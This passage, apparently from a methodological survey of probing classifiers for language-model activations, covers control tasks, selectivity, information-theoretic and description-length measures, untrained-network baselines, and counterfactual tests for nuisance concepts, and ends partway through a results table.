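Negative selectivity is just as easy to misread. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes on two Pythia language models at 19 points during training. For two properties, a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the syntax tree, selectivity was negative at every point. Word identity is easy to read from the residual stream, while these properties depend more on the surrounding sentence, so the random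 labels were easier to predict. Selectivity still rose steadily as the models learned, so the probes were evidently picking up something about syntax.

The same caution applies to *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, which used the control for part-of-speech tagging in six languages. Selectivity was positive at every layer in every language except Igbo. The paper attributes the exception to how little text from Igbo's language family the models had seen. That may well be right, but the selectivity score alone shows only that it was easier for the probe to memorise the control labels for Igbo words than to tag them.

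A more serious gap in the control is that random labels break every connection between the text and the label, so a cue that only accompanies the real label is useless on the control task and makes the probe look selective. A probe that detected only gender in the biographies that Klein used would name most occupations correctly and fail on randomly assigned ones. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a classifier that saw only which words occurred in each prompt, and no activations, predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.993. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) With permuted labels, the same classifier averaged 0.515. Its selectivity was therefore nearly perfect, although its performance gives no information about the model's activations.

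### When the shortcut is not a word

Most current probes look for properties of whole prompts, answers or reasoning steps, so memorizing a label for each word is not their most likely shortcut. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that control tasks suit properties of words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to sentences. The study of African languages had this problem with names, which can span several words, and with the topics of news articles, so it used comparisons with untrained networks instead.

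A common answer is to drop the word types and shuffle the labels over individual examples. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) does this for probes on a model that handles images and text, and calls it a control task. The control probes scored between 4.7 and 25.7 percent, and the study takes these low scores as support for its method. But if every picture has its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new pictures, however much it can memorise, so the score will be low unless something has leaked from the training data into the test data. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same procedure but claims only that shuffled labels check the association between labels and representations. It adds a separate classifier that sees only the text.

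Hewitt and Liang's control measures memorisation because a word such as "the" keeps the same random label in the training and test data, so a probe can learn the label from the word. A similar control for another task needs something else that recurs in both sets and that a probe could use as a key, such as the template of a prompt, the speaker in a dialogue or the position of a token. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigned each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D. Such a control measures memorisation only if the same questions occur in both the training and test data. Otherwise, it amounts to ordinary shuffling.

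Sometimes it is better to remove the shortcut than to run a control task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) studies how models count the letters in a word, and none of its test words appear in its training data. It argues that a control task would be irrelevant, since a probe that had only memorised the training words would fail on new ones. That argument holds for memorisation, but a probe might still use something that new words share with old ones, such as their length.

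Selectivity can be misleading when the control task is impossible to learn. Some of Wang and colleagues' probes predicted how common a sequence of tokens is, and their training and test data had no sequences in common. The control probes did worse than a constant guess, so their scores were negative, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. A selectivity higher than the real probe's score is a sign that the control may have been impossible to learn.

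### A worked case: activations from a chain of thought

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, had to design a control of this kind. They took the activation at each token of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and copied that activation into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it did not. They trained linear probes to predict this label from the activation alone, for 25 reasoning tasks on LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Because only 17 percent of the activations were recovering for LLaMA and 28 percent for Qwen, they measured performance by AUROC.

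The main concern here was that a probe might rely on an activation's position in the reasoning chain, rather than on a memorized dictionary of words. Earlier work had shown that activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore estimate an activation's rough position and predict the success rate for that position. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test for this shortcut.

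The origin control adapts Hewitt and Liang's method by assigning random labels to positions instead of word types. All activations at the fortieth token, for example, get the same label, and the random labels preserve the task's overall success rate. A probe can predict these labels only if it can recover the position and has memorised the label assigned to it.

The within-position control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among activations at the same position. For example, the fortieth token keeps exactly the same success rate, but the success labels there are assigned to questions at random. A probe trained on these labels can learn only the success rate at each position.

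| Mean AUROC over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity against the origin control | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity against the within-position control | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The origin control shows that the probes can partly recover position and could memorise labels for it. The within-position control shows that this would have helped them very little with the real labels, since a probe that used only the success rates would barely beat guessing. The gap of 0.284 for LLaMA is good evidence that its probes distinguish recovering activations from failed ones at the same point in the reasoning.

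All 50 probes had positive selectivity against the within-position control, but this makes the weakest ones look better than they are. For example, the Qwen probe's results on a task called Causal Judgement don't show that it works. Its AUROC was 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 between subsets of the questions, and its selectivity was 0.042 against the within-position control and −0.021 against the origin control.

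Mehrafarin and Konstas also tested each probe on the other 24 tasks, using only the within-position control for this test. Each task's random labels for its positions are unrelated to those of other tasks, so an origin control would fail on a new task whatever the probe had learned. The within-position controls transferred with an AUROC of 0.518 for LLaMA and 0.507 for Qwen, while the real probes averaged 0.663 and 0.630.

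Both controls concern position, so the probe could still rely on other shortcuts. Some questions are easier than others, and more of their activations recover the answer. A probe that recognised easy kinds of question would beat both controls without distinguishing good from bad moments within any one chain of reasoning. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for this, because it would preserve the question's success rate but randomise which of its activations are labelled as successes.

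### Choices to settle and report

The most important choice in a control task is which unit receives a random label. A report should name the shortcut the unit represents and give the share of test examples whose unit also occurs in training, since that share limits control accuracy. It should also describe how the data were split. For example, Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all activations from one question in the same split, so that no probe was tested on a chain of reasoning used to train it.

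The random labels should be as unevenly distributed as the real ones. In *Probing via Prompting*, the most common label covered 12.58 percent of words in the real task but only 6.58 percent in the control. A method that always predicted the most common label would therefore have had a selectivity of 6 points without learning anything.

The real probe and the control probe should differ only in their labels, but this is harder to ensure when the probe has settings to tune. Mehrafarin and Konstas chose the strength of the penalty on the real task and reused it for the control, so that both probes had the same setting. However, a penalty that suits the real labels may lower the control probe's accuracy and so inflate selectivity. Tuning the control separately, and reporting both versions, would show whether the choice of penalty affects selectivity.

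A single random permutation can give a misleading result by chance, so *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten. Each permutation moved whole label sequences from one input to another, which preserved any information a token's position gives about its label. On a parity task (odd or even), guessing from position gives an accuracy of .5000. The real probes reached at least .9997, while the control probes stayed between .4980 and .5020, a range narrow enough that no significance test is needed.

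The type of randomisation can also determine whether a direction passes the control. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* compared its directions with two floors, one from permuted labels and one from random vectors. The real directions fell below the random-vector floor in six of seven models but below the permuted-label floor in only three. The study used permuted labels as its main control because the random-vector floor was higher and made it too easy to conclude that a direction had failed.

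A report should give both accuracies as well as their difference, because a probe that scores 97 percent on the real task and 71 percent on the control has the same selectivity as a very different probe that scores 50 and 24. The accuracy measure should also be checked. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained neural-network probes to predict a model's answer to simple questions, and counted a prediction as correct if the answer was among the probe's ten best guesses. For the colours of objects, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.4 percent with real labels and 88.2 percent with shuffled ones. Both scores are high because ten guesses cover nearly all the common colours.

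Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 5 points before counting a probe as successful, since some test sets had only 80 to 150 examples and smaller differences could easily be noise. That rule excluded a probe for the first letter of a word, which scored 33.1 percent against 30.9 for its control. It also excluded the colour probes on all six models. But on one of those models, the logit lens, which requires no training, ranked the right colour among its top ten tokens 72.9 percent of the time. So at least one model had the colour in its activations even though its colour probe did not beat the control by 5 points.

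## Baselines and measures of how much the probe had to learn

Selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued instead that researchers who want to measure how much information an activation carries about a label should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. A less accurate probe underestimates the amount. They also showed that this amount depends on the text rather than the model.

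### The data-processing objection

Because a model computes its activation $h$ from a text $X$ by a fixed rule, the mutual information with any label $Z$ satisfies

$$I(Z;h) \le I(Z;X)$$

By the data-processing inequality, a language model's activations can't contain more information about a label than the input sentence does. In principle, they contain just as much, because two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activation, so someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its activation. A perfect part-of-speech probe on BERT would therefore measure how fully a sentence determines its words' parts of speech, which is a fact about English. A perfect probe on a network with random weights would get the same result, provided that network also gave each sentence its own activations.

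*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematical problem with one correct answer. The question already determines the answer, so the uncertainty about the answer given the question is zero, and by this measure a model that solves the problem adds no information.

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, so they introduced control functions. A control function $c$ strips something out of the activation. For example, it might discard the context and return one fixed vector for each word. The gain is the information that the full activation carries beyond the stripped version:

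$$G = I(Z;h) - I(Z;c(h)) = H(Z\mid c(h)) - H(Z\mid h)$$

Pimentel and colleagues compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. They trained a probe on each and subtracted the losses on held-out text to estimate the gain from context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The fastText vectors left 0.39 bits of it and BERT left 0.23, for a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the total. The gain for part of speech was positive in only five of eleven languages. For dependency labels, such as whether a word is a subject or an object, BERT did better in all eleven, but by 12 percent at most.

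In Turkish, the estimated gain in information about parts of speech from using BERT's activations instead of word vectors was −0.13 bits. The true gain can't be negative, because the activations must contain at least as much information as the word vectors. The estimate was negative because the probe on BERT fell further short of extracting the information available to it. A measure that ignores how hard information is to extract can't explain this result.

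Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, based their reply on this difficulty. An encrypted document carries the same information about its topic as the decrypted version, but a reader without the key can use only the decrypted version. Decryption makes the information usable, and a language model might do something similar to a sentence. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that looking for syntax in activations makes no sense when information is the measure, whereas Hewitt and colleagues rejected information as the measure. The two groups partly agree, because Pimentel and colleagues also urged researchers to define ease of extraction, though they did not attempt it themselves.

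### How far the two kinds of control agree

A control task randomises the labels and a control function degrades the activations. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that the two are nearly equivalent. They started by splitting a probe's expected loss $L$ into three parts:

$$L = H(Z) - I(Z;h) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The last term measures how far the probe's predictions $q$ are from the true probabilities $p$. A loss can be low because the activation is informative or because the probe has fitted the task closely. Zhu and Rudzicz therefore defended the distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues had called a false dichotomy.

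If both controls use loss instead of accuracy, each estimates the information in the activation with an error equal to the difference between two of these KL terms, plus constants. Nobody can compute the KL terms. The derivation also assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations. This is false when each word always gets the same label, because the activation identifies the word. For probes on the same activations, though, this only changes a constant.

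The experiment is much less convincing than the algebra. Zhu and Rudzicz trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings and ranked them by selectivity (in accuracy) and by gain (in loss). The rank correlations were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They wrote that the criteria "highly agree", reasoning that the accuracy and loss versions of a single control correlated no better, but those correlations were also tiny, at 0.06 to 0.18. Selecting by gain instead of selectivity can easily lead to a different probe, and switching from accuracy to loss can change the choice just as much.

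### Description length

One way to measure ease is to count what the probe had to learn along the way. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has both the activations and their labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. They agree in advance on a type of probe, its random seed and its training procedure. Alice sends a first block of labels uncoded. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next one, where a label costs $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gave it. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is the online code length:

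$$L_{\text{online}} = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S}\;\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{block }b}\bigl(-\log_2 q_b(z_j\mid h_j)\bigr)$$

Here $K$ is the number of possible labels, $n_1$ is the number of labels in the first block, $S$ is the number of blocks, and $q_b(z_j\mid h_j)$ is the probability that the probe trained on all blocks before block $b$ assigns to the correct label $z_j$.

Take an invented case with 1,000 labels, each yes or no. Uncoded, they cost 1,000 bits.

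| Block | Labels | Cost in bits | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 300 | 120 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 500 | 150 | 0.3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 430 | 0.43 |

The compression is 1,000 divided by 430, or 2.33. Suppose instead that the labels are random but fixed for each word, so that the probe can only memorise them. It learns slowly, so the later blocks still take many bits to encode, and the total is 895 bits, a compression of 1.12. The second probe might reach a similar accuracy to the first, but it would need far more labels.

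Voita and Titov got a similar result when they repeated the ELMo tagging experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. The code lengths below are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real tags | Accuracy: random labels | Code: real tags | Code: random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

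On the embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real tags, but the random labels took nearly twice as many bits to encode. Code length was also steadier than accuracy. Changing the random seed reversed which of the first two layers had the higher accuracy, but didn't change the order of their code lengths. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on the embedding layer was higher for the random labels in eight, while code length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

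Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, in which Alice's message explicitly includes a description of the probe's weights. Training then removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the labels. On the model's first layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random labels. The variational code needs a special kind of probe, while the online code needs only an ordinary one, trained several times.

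Code length still depends on choices such as block sizes and the training procedure. A short code also doesn't show that the model worked out the label from context. If an activation makes the word easy to identify, the probe needs fewer examples to learn each word's usual tag. The random labels had the shortest codes on the embedding layer and the longest on the second layer, so this advantage shrinks with depth. It may explain part of the first layer's lead over the second on the real tags.

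### Usable information and conditional probing

Another measure fixes the class of probes and ignores how many examples they need. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of probes, such as all linear ones. Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Z) = H_{\mathcal V}(Z) - H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid h)$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Z\mid h)$ is the lowest expected loss that any probe in the family could reach, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Z)$ is the same quantity without the activation. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing can increase it, as decryption does for a reader. The choice of family is then part of the claim. Hewitt and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the form in which the model encodes the property.

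They used this idea to repair a flaw in the usual way of handling baselines, which is to subtract the baseline's score from the activation's. Imagine a layer that encodes parts of speech only where a word departs from its usual tag. Such cases are rare, so a probe on this layer would do worse than one on plain word vectors, and the subtraction would give a negative number. But the layer holds exactly the information that needs context. Conditional probing gives the baseline $B$ to both probes:

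$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;h]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf 0])$$

The first probe's input is the baseline vector concatenated with the activation. The second probe's input is the baseline vector concatenated with zeros. Comparing the two probes measures only what the activation adds to the baseline, without penalizing the activation for lacking information the baseline already supplies.

With unlimited probes, subtracting the embedding layer's score and conditioning on that layer would give the same result, because the activation already determines the word. With linear probes on ELMo, the results differed. Subtracting gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditioning gave 0.22 and 0.20. Conditioning halved the first layer's lead, so much of the second layer's apparent weakness came from word identity becoming harder to read.

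Part-of-speech information had seemed to fade in the later layers of RoBERTa, a twelve-layer relative of BERT. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available in the embeddings faded. Conditioning on the embeddings did not change the trends across layers for named entities or sentiment.

### Accuracy against complexity

Researchers can also plot many probes instead of choosing one. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) plots each probe as a point, with its complexity on one axis and its accuracy on the other. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other is both simpler and more accurate. The optimal probes for each kind of activation form a curve, which is summarised by the area under it over a fixed range of complexity, called the Pareto hypervolume.

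They measured complexity in two main ways. For linear probes, they used the size or rank of the weight matrix. For neural networks, they shuffled the labels and measured how accurately a probe of the same design could fit its training data, because the aim was to measure its capacity to memorise. Unlike the shuffling in a control task, this shuffling ignores word types.

Judging activations by their simplest probes alone absurdly favored one-hot encoding, which represents a word only by its place in a dictionary and contains no grammatical information. Even when the comparison covered the full range of probe complexity, fastText and one-hot vectors gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level in Basque, Finnish and Turkish.

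Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the tagging task was too easy, because a dictionary built from the training text was enough to tag 86 percent of English words. They switched to dependency parsing, where the probe has to recover the whole tree of a sentence. In English, BERT's hypervolume was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText, 0.39 for random word vectors and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. Marathi was the exception, with 0.25 for BERT and 0.27 for fastText, but its training set has only about 3,000 words.

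The curves show whether a comparison depends on the probe's size, which a single selectivity score can hide. But they don't give a neutral definition of size. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of definition affects the findings, and they raise the same problem for the variational code, where someone could choose the prior assumptions about the weights to favour a particular probe.

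### Choosing the baselines

All the measures above need a baseline to compare the activations with. Each baseline removes a different part of what the probe could rely on, so each tests a different rival explanation.

| What the probe receives | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| A new random vector for every token | The frequencies of the labels are enough |
| Features of the text, such as character sequences | The wording gives the label away |
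| The model's embedding layer | The words give it away without their context |
| Activations from an untrained model of the same architecture | Any network of this design would make the label readable |
| Real activations, with random labels fixed for each word | The probe memorised the labels |

A random-vector baseline has to match the explanation it is meant to test. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) draws a separate random vector for each token, trains a probe on these vectors and subtracts that probe's score, which removes only what the label frequencies could explain. *Pareto Probing* uses the same random vector every time a word type appears. A probe can then memorise the labels that go with each word, which makes this baseline much harder to beat.

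For whole prompts, the text-only classifier is usually the most informative baseline, because shuffled labels can't reveal whether the wording gives away the answer. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* bases its classifier on every run of three to five characters in the scenario, giving more weight to runs found in few scenarios. The classifier's input includes neither the model's activations nor its written reasoning. If it performs as well as the probe, the dataset can't show that the model did more than read surface cues, although the model may still have the concept.

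The text classifier should be simple, because it is meant to test whether the wording of the text reveals the answers. By the data-processing inequality, the text contains any information about the answers that a probe could find in the model's activations, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could match any probe. Fine-tuning another large language model on the text would instead test whether the task is learnable.

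When a label belongs to a whole prompt and the probe reads the activation at the last token, that token's embedding may be a poor baseline, since many prompts end in the same punctuation mark. The average of all the tokens' embeddings is a fairer baseline, and Hewitt and colleagues used it for the sentiment of sentences.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* also multiplies each activation by a random matrix that reduces it to 64 numbers. Much of the original information can survive this, so the compressed activations are not a chance baseline. A high score on them shows that the property withstands compression, and doesn't count against the original probe.

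### What untrained networks have yielded

Probes do surprisingly well on untrained networks. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word. They compared trained LSTMs with ones that kept their random initial weights. The table gives part-of-speech accuracy on the first layer. The trained network is a language model trained on 63 million sentences, and the last column gives the accuracy of assigning each word its most frequent tag.

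| Share of labelled data used to train the probe | Untrained network | Trained network | Most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7 | 96.7 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.0 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

With all the labels, the untrained network came within three points of the trained one and beat networks trained to reproduce their own input. With 1 percent of the labels, it scored below the dictionary. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a random network preserves traces of the neighbouring words, and that a probe with enough data can memorise combinations of words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to name the neighbouring words from an activation. Probes did better at this on the untrained networks than on any trained one.

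They also found that in the untrained networks, the first layer scored higher than the second at tagging, 93.7 to 90.5 percent. Part of the first layer's advantage in trained networks may therefore come from the architecture. A claim that training placed a property at a certain layer also requires the untrained network's scores for each layer.

Code length separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embedding layer with random ones. On the first layer, part-of-speech accuracy fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 percent, while the online code grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits. The code for the embedding layer alone was 462,000 bits. Context therefore helped even when random weights combined it, but much less than with trained weights. But for coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational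 code on the second layer was slightly longer for the trained model, at 56,800 bits against 54,300, although the online code was shorter.

An ELMo baseline that keeps the trained word vectors but randomises the later layers tests what those layers learned. To test whether training contributed anything at all, the researcher has to randomise the word vectors as well. A report should state which baseline the researcher used.

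A single random network may also score unusually high or low. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares sentiment probes on BERT with probes on 100 random reinitialisations, which gives a distribution of scores to test against. In a second experiment, on spatial information, it keeps the model's embeddings and randomises everything above them 100 times. A linear probe on the last layer of these randomised networks explained about 38 percent of the variance, so a comparison with random guessing would have attributed structure to the trained layers that was already in the embeddings. The trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones in its final layers. That rules out chance, but it doesn't show how large the improvement is, because if random networks of one design all score much alike, even a small improvement can be many standard deviations.

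The baseline matters just as much for tools that search for concepts without labels, since there are none to randomise. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, and researchers use automated scores to judge how interpretable those features are. Heap and colleagues fitted such autoencoders to transformers with random weights and found that the scores did not distinguish these from trained transformers (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025). A good interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

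Other methods do pass the test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in single dimensions of the activations. Its average detection scores were 0.763 to 0.844 in three trained models and 0.603 to 0.679 in random versions of them, with 0.5 being chance. At its threshold of 0.75, it found none of 175 features in the random versions of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 in the random version of Mistral. It used only one random seed, but the difference is large. The paper attributes the random versions' above-chance scores to similarities between the input embeddings, which survive random processing.

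### Predicting the activation from several features

Accuracy scores for two properties are hard to compare, even with good baselines. In *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026), linear probes on the speech model wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent (averaged over classes, at the best layer for each). This doesn't mean that the speaker affects the activations more, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the number of possible answers.

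Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction. It is a linear regression that predicts the activation from many features of the input at once, such as the speaker, the sounds, the words and the syntax. Its error is the share of the activations' variance that it fails to explain:

$$UV = \frac{SS_{\text{res}}}{SS_{\text{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

The experimenter removes one group of features, refits the regression and records how much the unexplained variance rises. The rise is the variance that group explains beyond what the other features explain.

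In wav2vec2, removing information about speech sounds raised the error more than removing information about the speaker, although the accuracies might suggest the opposite. Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to identify speakers. In the top layers of the fine-tuned model, removing speaker information left nearly all the variance unexplained, while removing sound information changed almost nothing. An ordinary probe could still decode the sounds from those layers well above the baseline.

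Shen and colleagues also used the method to test whether syntax is decodable from BERT only because words tend to have particular grammatical roles. Word vectors contributed more than syntactic features, but removing the syntactic features raised the error even when the word vectors were kept, so they conclude that word identity can't fully explain the syntactic information. But their syntactic features include the word's position and the length of the sentence, which the word vectors hardly predict. BERT receives each word's position as part of its input, so some of the contribution they credit to syntax may come from position. Removing the parts of speech separately from the positions would show how much of it does.

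The size of a feature group also affects its apparent contribution. The word vectors had 100 dimensions and the acoustic features had 25. When Shen and colleagues compressed the word vectors to 25 dimensions, the vectors kept only about 57 percent of their contribution to wav2vec2, and at 10 dimensions they kept about 29 percent. The researchers therefore trust comparisons of one feature group across several models more than rankings of different groups within one model.

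## Testing whether the score follows a correlated concept instead

A probe can beat both a control task and an untrained network even when its score mixes the target concept with another one. To detect the mixture, a tester has to find or create cases where one concept is present without the other.

### Two scores with the same accuracy

In Klein's construction, the pure score $T$ and the mixed score $T + \alpha N$ both have an AUROC of 1 for the target, but only the mixed score responds to the nuisance. For restaurant reviews, let $T$ be 1 if the reviewer liked the service and $N$ be 1 if they liked the food, and set $\alpha$ to 0.6. The mixed score is 0 if the reviewer liked neither, 0.6 if they liked only the food, 1 if they liked only the service and 1.6 if they liked both. Changing only the sentence about the food from criticism to praise raises the mixed score by 0.6.

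When the scores are noisy, the mixed score can have a higher AUROC than the pure score, so choosing by AUROC can select the wrong one. For example, if service and food sentiment agree in 90 percent of the test reviews, and both scores include normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.4, the pure score's AUROC is 0.96 and the mixed score's is 0.99. The mixed score does better because food sentiment helps to predict service sentiment.

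*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can also use a nuisance feature when doing so doesn't improve its accuracy. The proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the closest training examples. Suppose the target's own feature is +1 on the closest positive examples and −1 on the closest negative ones. A probe that uses only this feature classifies everything correctly, with a margin of 1. If a nuisance feature is +0.5 and −0.5 on those same examples, giving it half as much weight as the target's feature raises the margin to $1.25/\sqrt{1.25}$, or about 1.12. The nuisance feature needs to correlate with the label only on those few examples. Logistic regression, a common way to train linear probes, approaches the same boundary if the classes are perfectly separable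 and training runs long enough.

### Naming the nuisances

Nobody can test a probe against every other concept, so the tester needs a list of concepts to check. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, recommend writing this list alongside the definition of the target concept, before building the measure. They write about social scientists who use text embeddings, vectors that summarise a document, to measure things like the novelty of a scientific paper. A large distance between two papers' embeddings might reflect a new idea or just a different subfield's jargon, so the list should include topic, along with style and length. They also suggest collecting documents that experts agree are high, low or borderline on the concept, scoring them with the measure, and asking independent experts which cues seem to drive the scores.

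A score can also follow the format of the prompt. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* computed directions that separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. Both kinds of prompt contained the same tasks but used different wrappers, the text that frames a task as a test or as real use. Two directions from the same pair of wrappers but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two directions from different pairs of wrappers had a similarity of 0.3749. Only 27.3 percent of the variance in direction was common to all wrappers. Refitting on new tasks, a normal reliability check, would therefore have made the direction look almost perfect, even though most of it depended on the wording of the wrappers.

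### Measuring dependence on a nuisance

Once the tester has labels for both $T$ and $N$, Klein's procedure compares ordinary accuracy with several measures of dependence. Ordinary accuracy, called DEC (for decodability), is the score's AUROC for the target on test data where $T$ and $N$ are as correlated as in training.

Leakage is how well the score separates the two values of the nuisance while the target stays fixed. Among reviews with good service, the tester computes the AUROC for ranking good food above bad food, then does the same among reviews with bad service, and averages the two distances from chance:

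$$|\mathrm{Leak}| = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t\in\{0,1\}}\bigl|\mathrm{AUROC}(s\to N\mid T=t)-0.5\bigr|$$

It runs from 0 to 0.5. Because binary labels are coarse, even a pure score can leak. For example, reviewers who loved the food may also praise the service more warmly, and a pure service score would then rank their reviews higher among the positive ones.

The conflict score is the AUROC for the target on only those cases where the target and nuisance disagree:

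$$\mathrm{Conflict} = \mathrm{AUROC}(s\to T\mid T\neq N)$$

A score that depends more on the food than on the service falls below 0.5 on this measure. The score $-N$, which ignores the service, would get a 1, so a high value doesn't prove that a score tracks only the service. Klein calls the measure a stress test for this reason.

The most direct measure uses edited text. The tester changes a text $x$ into $x'$ so that only the nuisance changes, and records how far the score moves:

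$$\mathrm{CF}_N = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\bigl[d\,(s(x')-s(x))\bigr]}{\Delta_T}$$

Here $d$ is +1 if the edit changes the nuisance to the value that usually accompanied $T=1$ in training, and −1 if the edit does the reverse. $\Delta_T$ is the average difference in score between the two target classes, on data where $T$ and $N$ are uncorrelated. A $\mathrm{CF}_N$ of 0 means no net shift, and 1 means that changing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the target class would. Opposite shifts can cancel, so Klein also reports $|\mathrm{CF}_N|$, which averages the absolute changes.

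Almost any edit moves a score a little, so placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms, show how much movement to expect when neither concept changes. $\mathrm{CF}_T$ is calculated in the same way from edits that flip only the target, and it should be close to 1. The noisy scores above give the following measures.

| Measure | Pure score, $T$ | Mixed score, $T + 0.6N$ |
|---|---|---|
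| DEC, with 90 percent agreement | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Leakage | 0 | 0.36 |
| Conflict | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| $\mathrm{CF}_N$ | 0 | 0.6 |
| $\mathrm{CF}_T$ | 1 | 1 |

Without the noise, the conflict cases would not have revealed the problem, because a review that praises only the service scores 1 and one that praises only the food scores 0.6. The target edits don't reveal it with or without the noise.

These measures have no natural pass mark. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) describes a similar problem with the traditional check that, for example, a depression scale does not measure anxiety. That check compares correlations, which describe the overlap but give no principled threshold for calling it a violation. Placebo edits at least provide a lower limit for the threshold, and how much more shift is tolerable depends on the use. A gender shift of 0.1 might not matter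 to someone sorting biographies by occupation, but it would matter to someone comparing the scores of male and female surgeons.

### Equally accurate probes on reviews and biographies

Klein applied these measures to Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B in four settings. One used CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews that crowd workers rewrote to flip the opinion of a single aspect, such as the food. Another used biographies of surgeons and nurses from the BiasBios dataset. The other two used Amazon product reviews, with negative sentiment as the target. The nuisance was negation ("not", "never") in one and first-person wording ("I", "my") in the other. A language model wrote the edits for the biographies and the Amazon reviews.

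For each setting and model, Klein fitted 70 standard extractors, ten at each of seven layers. Each extractor computes a linear score from the residual stream averaged over a text's tokens. The ten were the difference between the two classes' average activations, logistic regression with five penalty strengths, and four versions of partial least squares regression. Klein fitted each one to three samples of 2,000 texts. In the main condition, the target and the nuisance agreed in 90 percent of the training texts, close to their natural agreement in the biographies.

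The table shows the range of $\mathrm{CF}_N$ among extractors whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best one's, to within 0.01.

| Setting | Nuisance edits kept | $\mathrm{CF}_N$, Qwen | $\mathrm{CF}_N$, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB: service, with food as nuisance | 86 of 210 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
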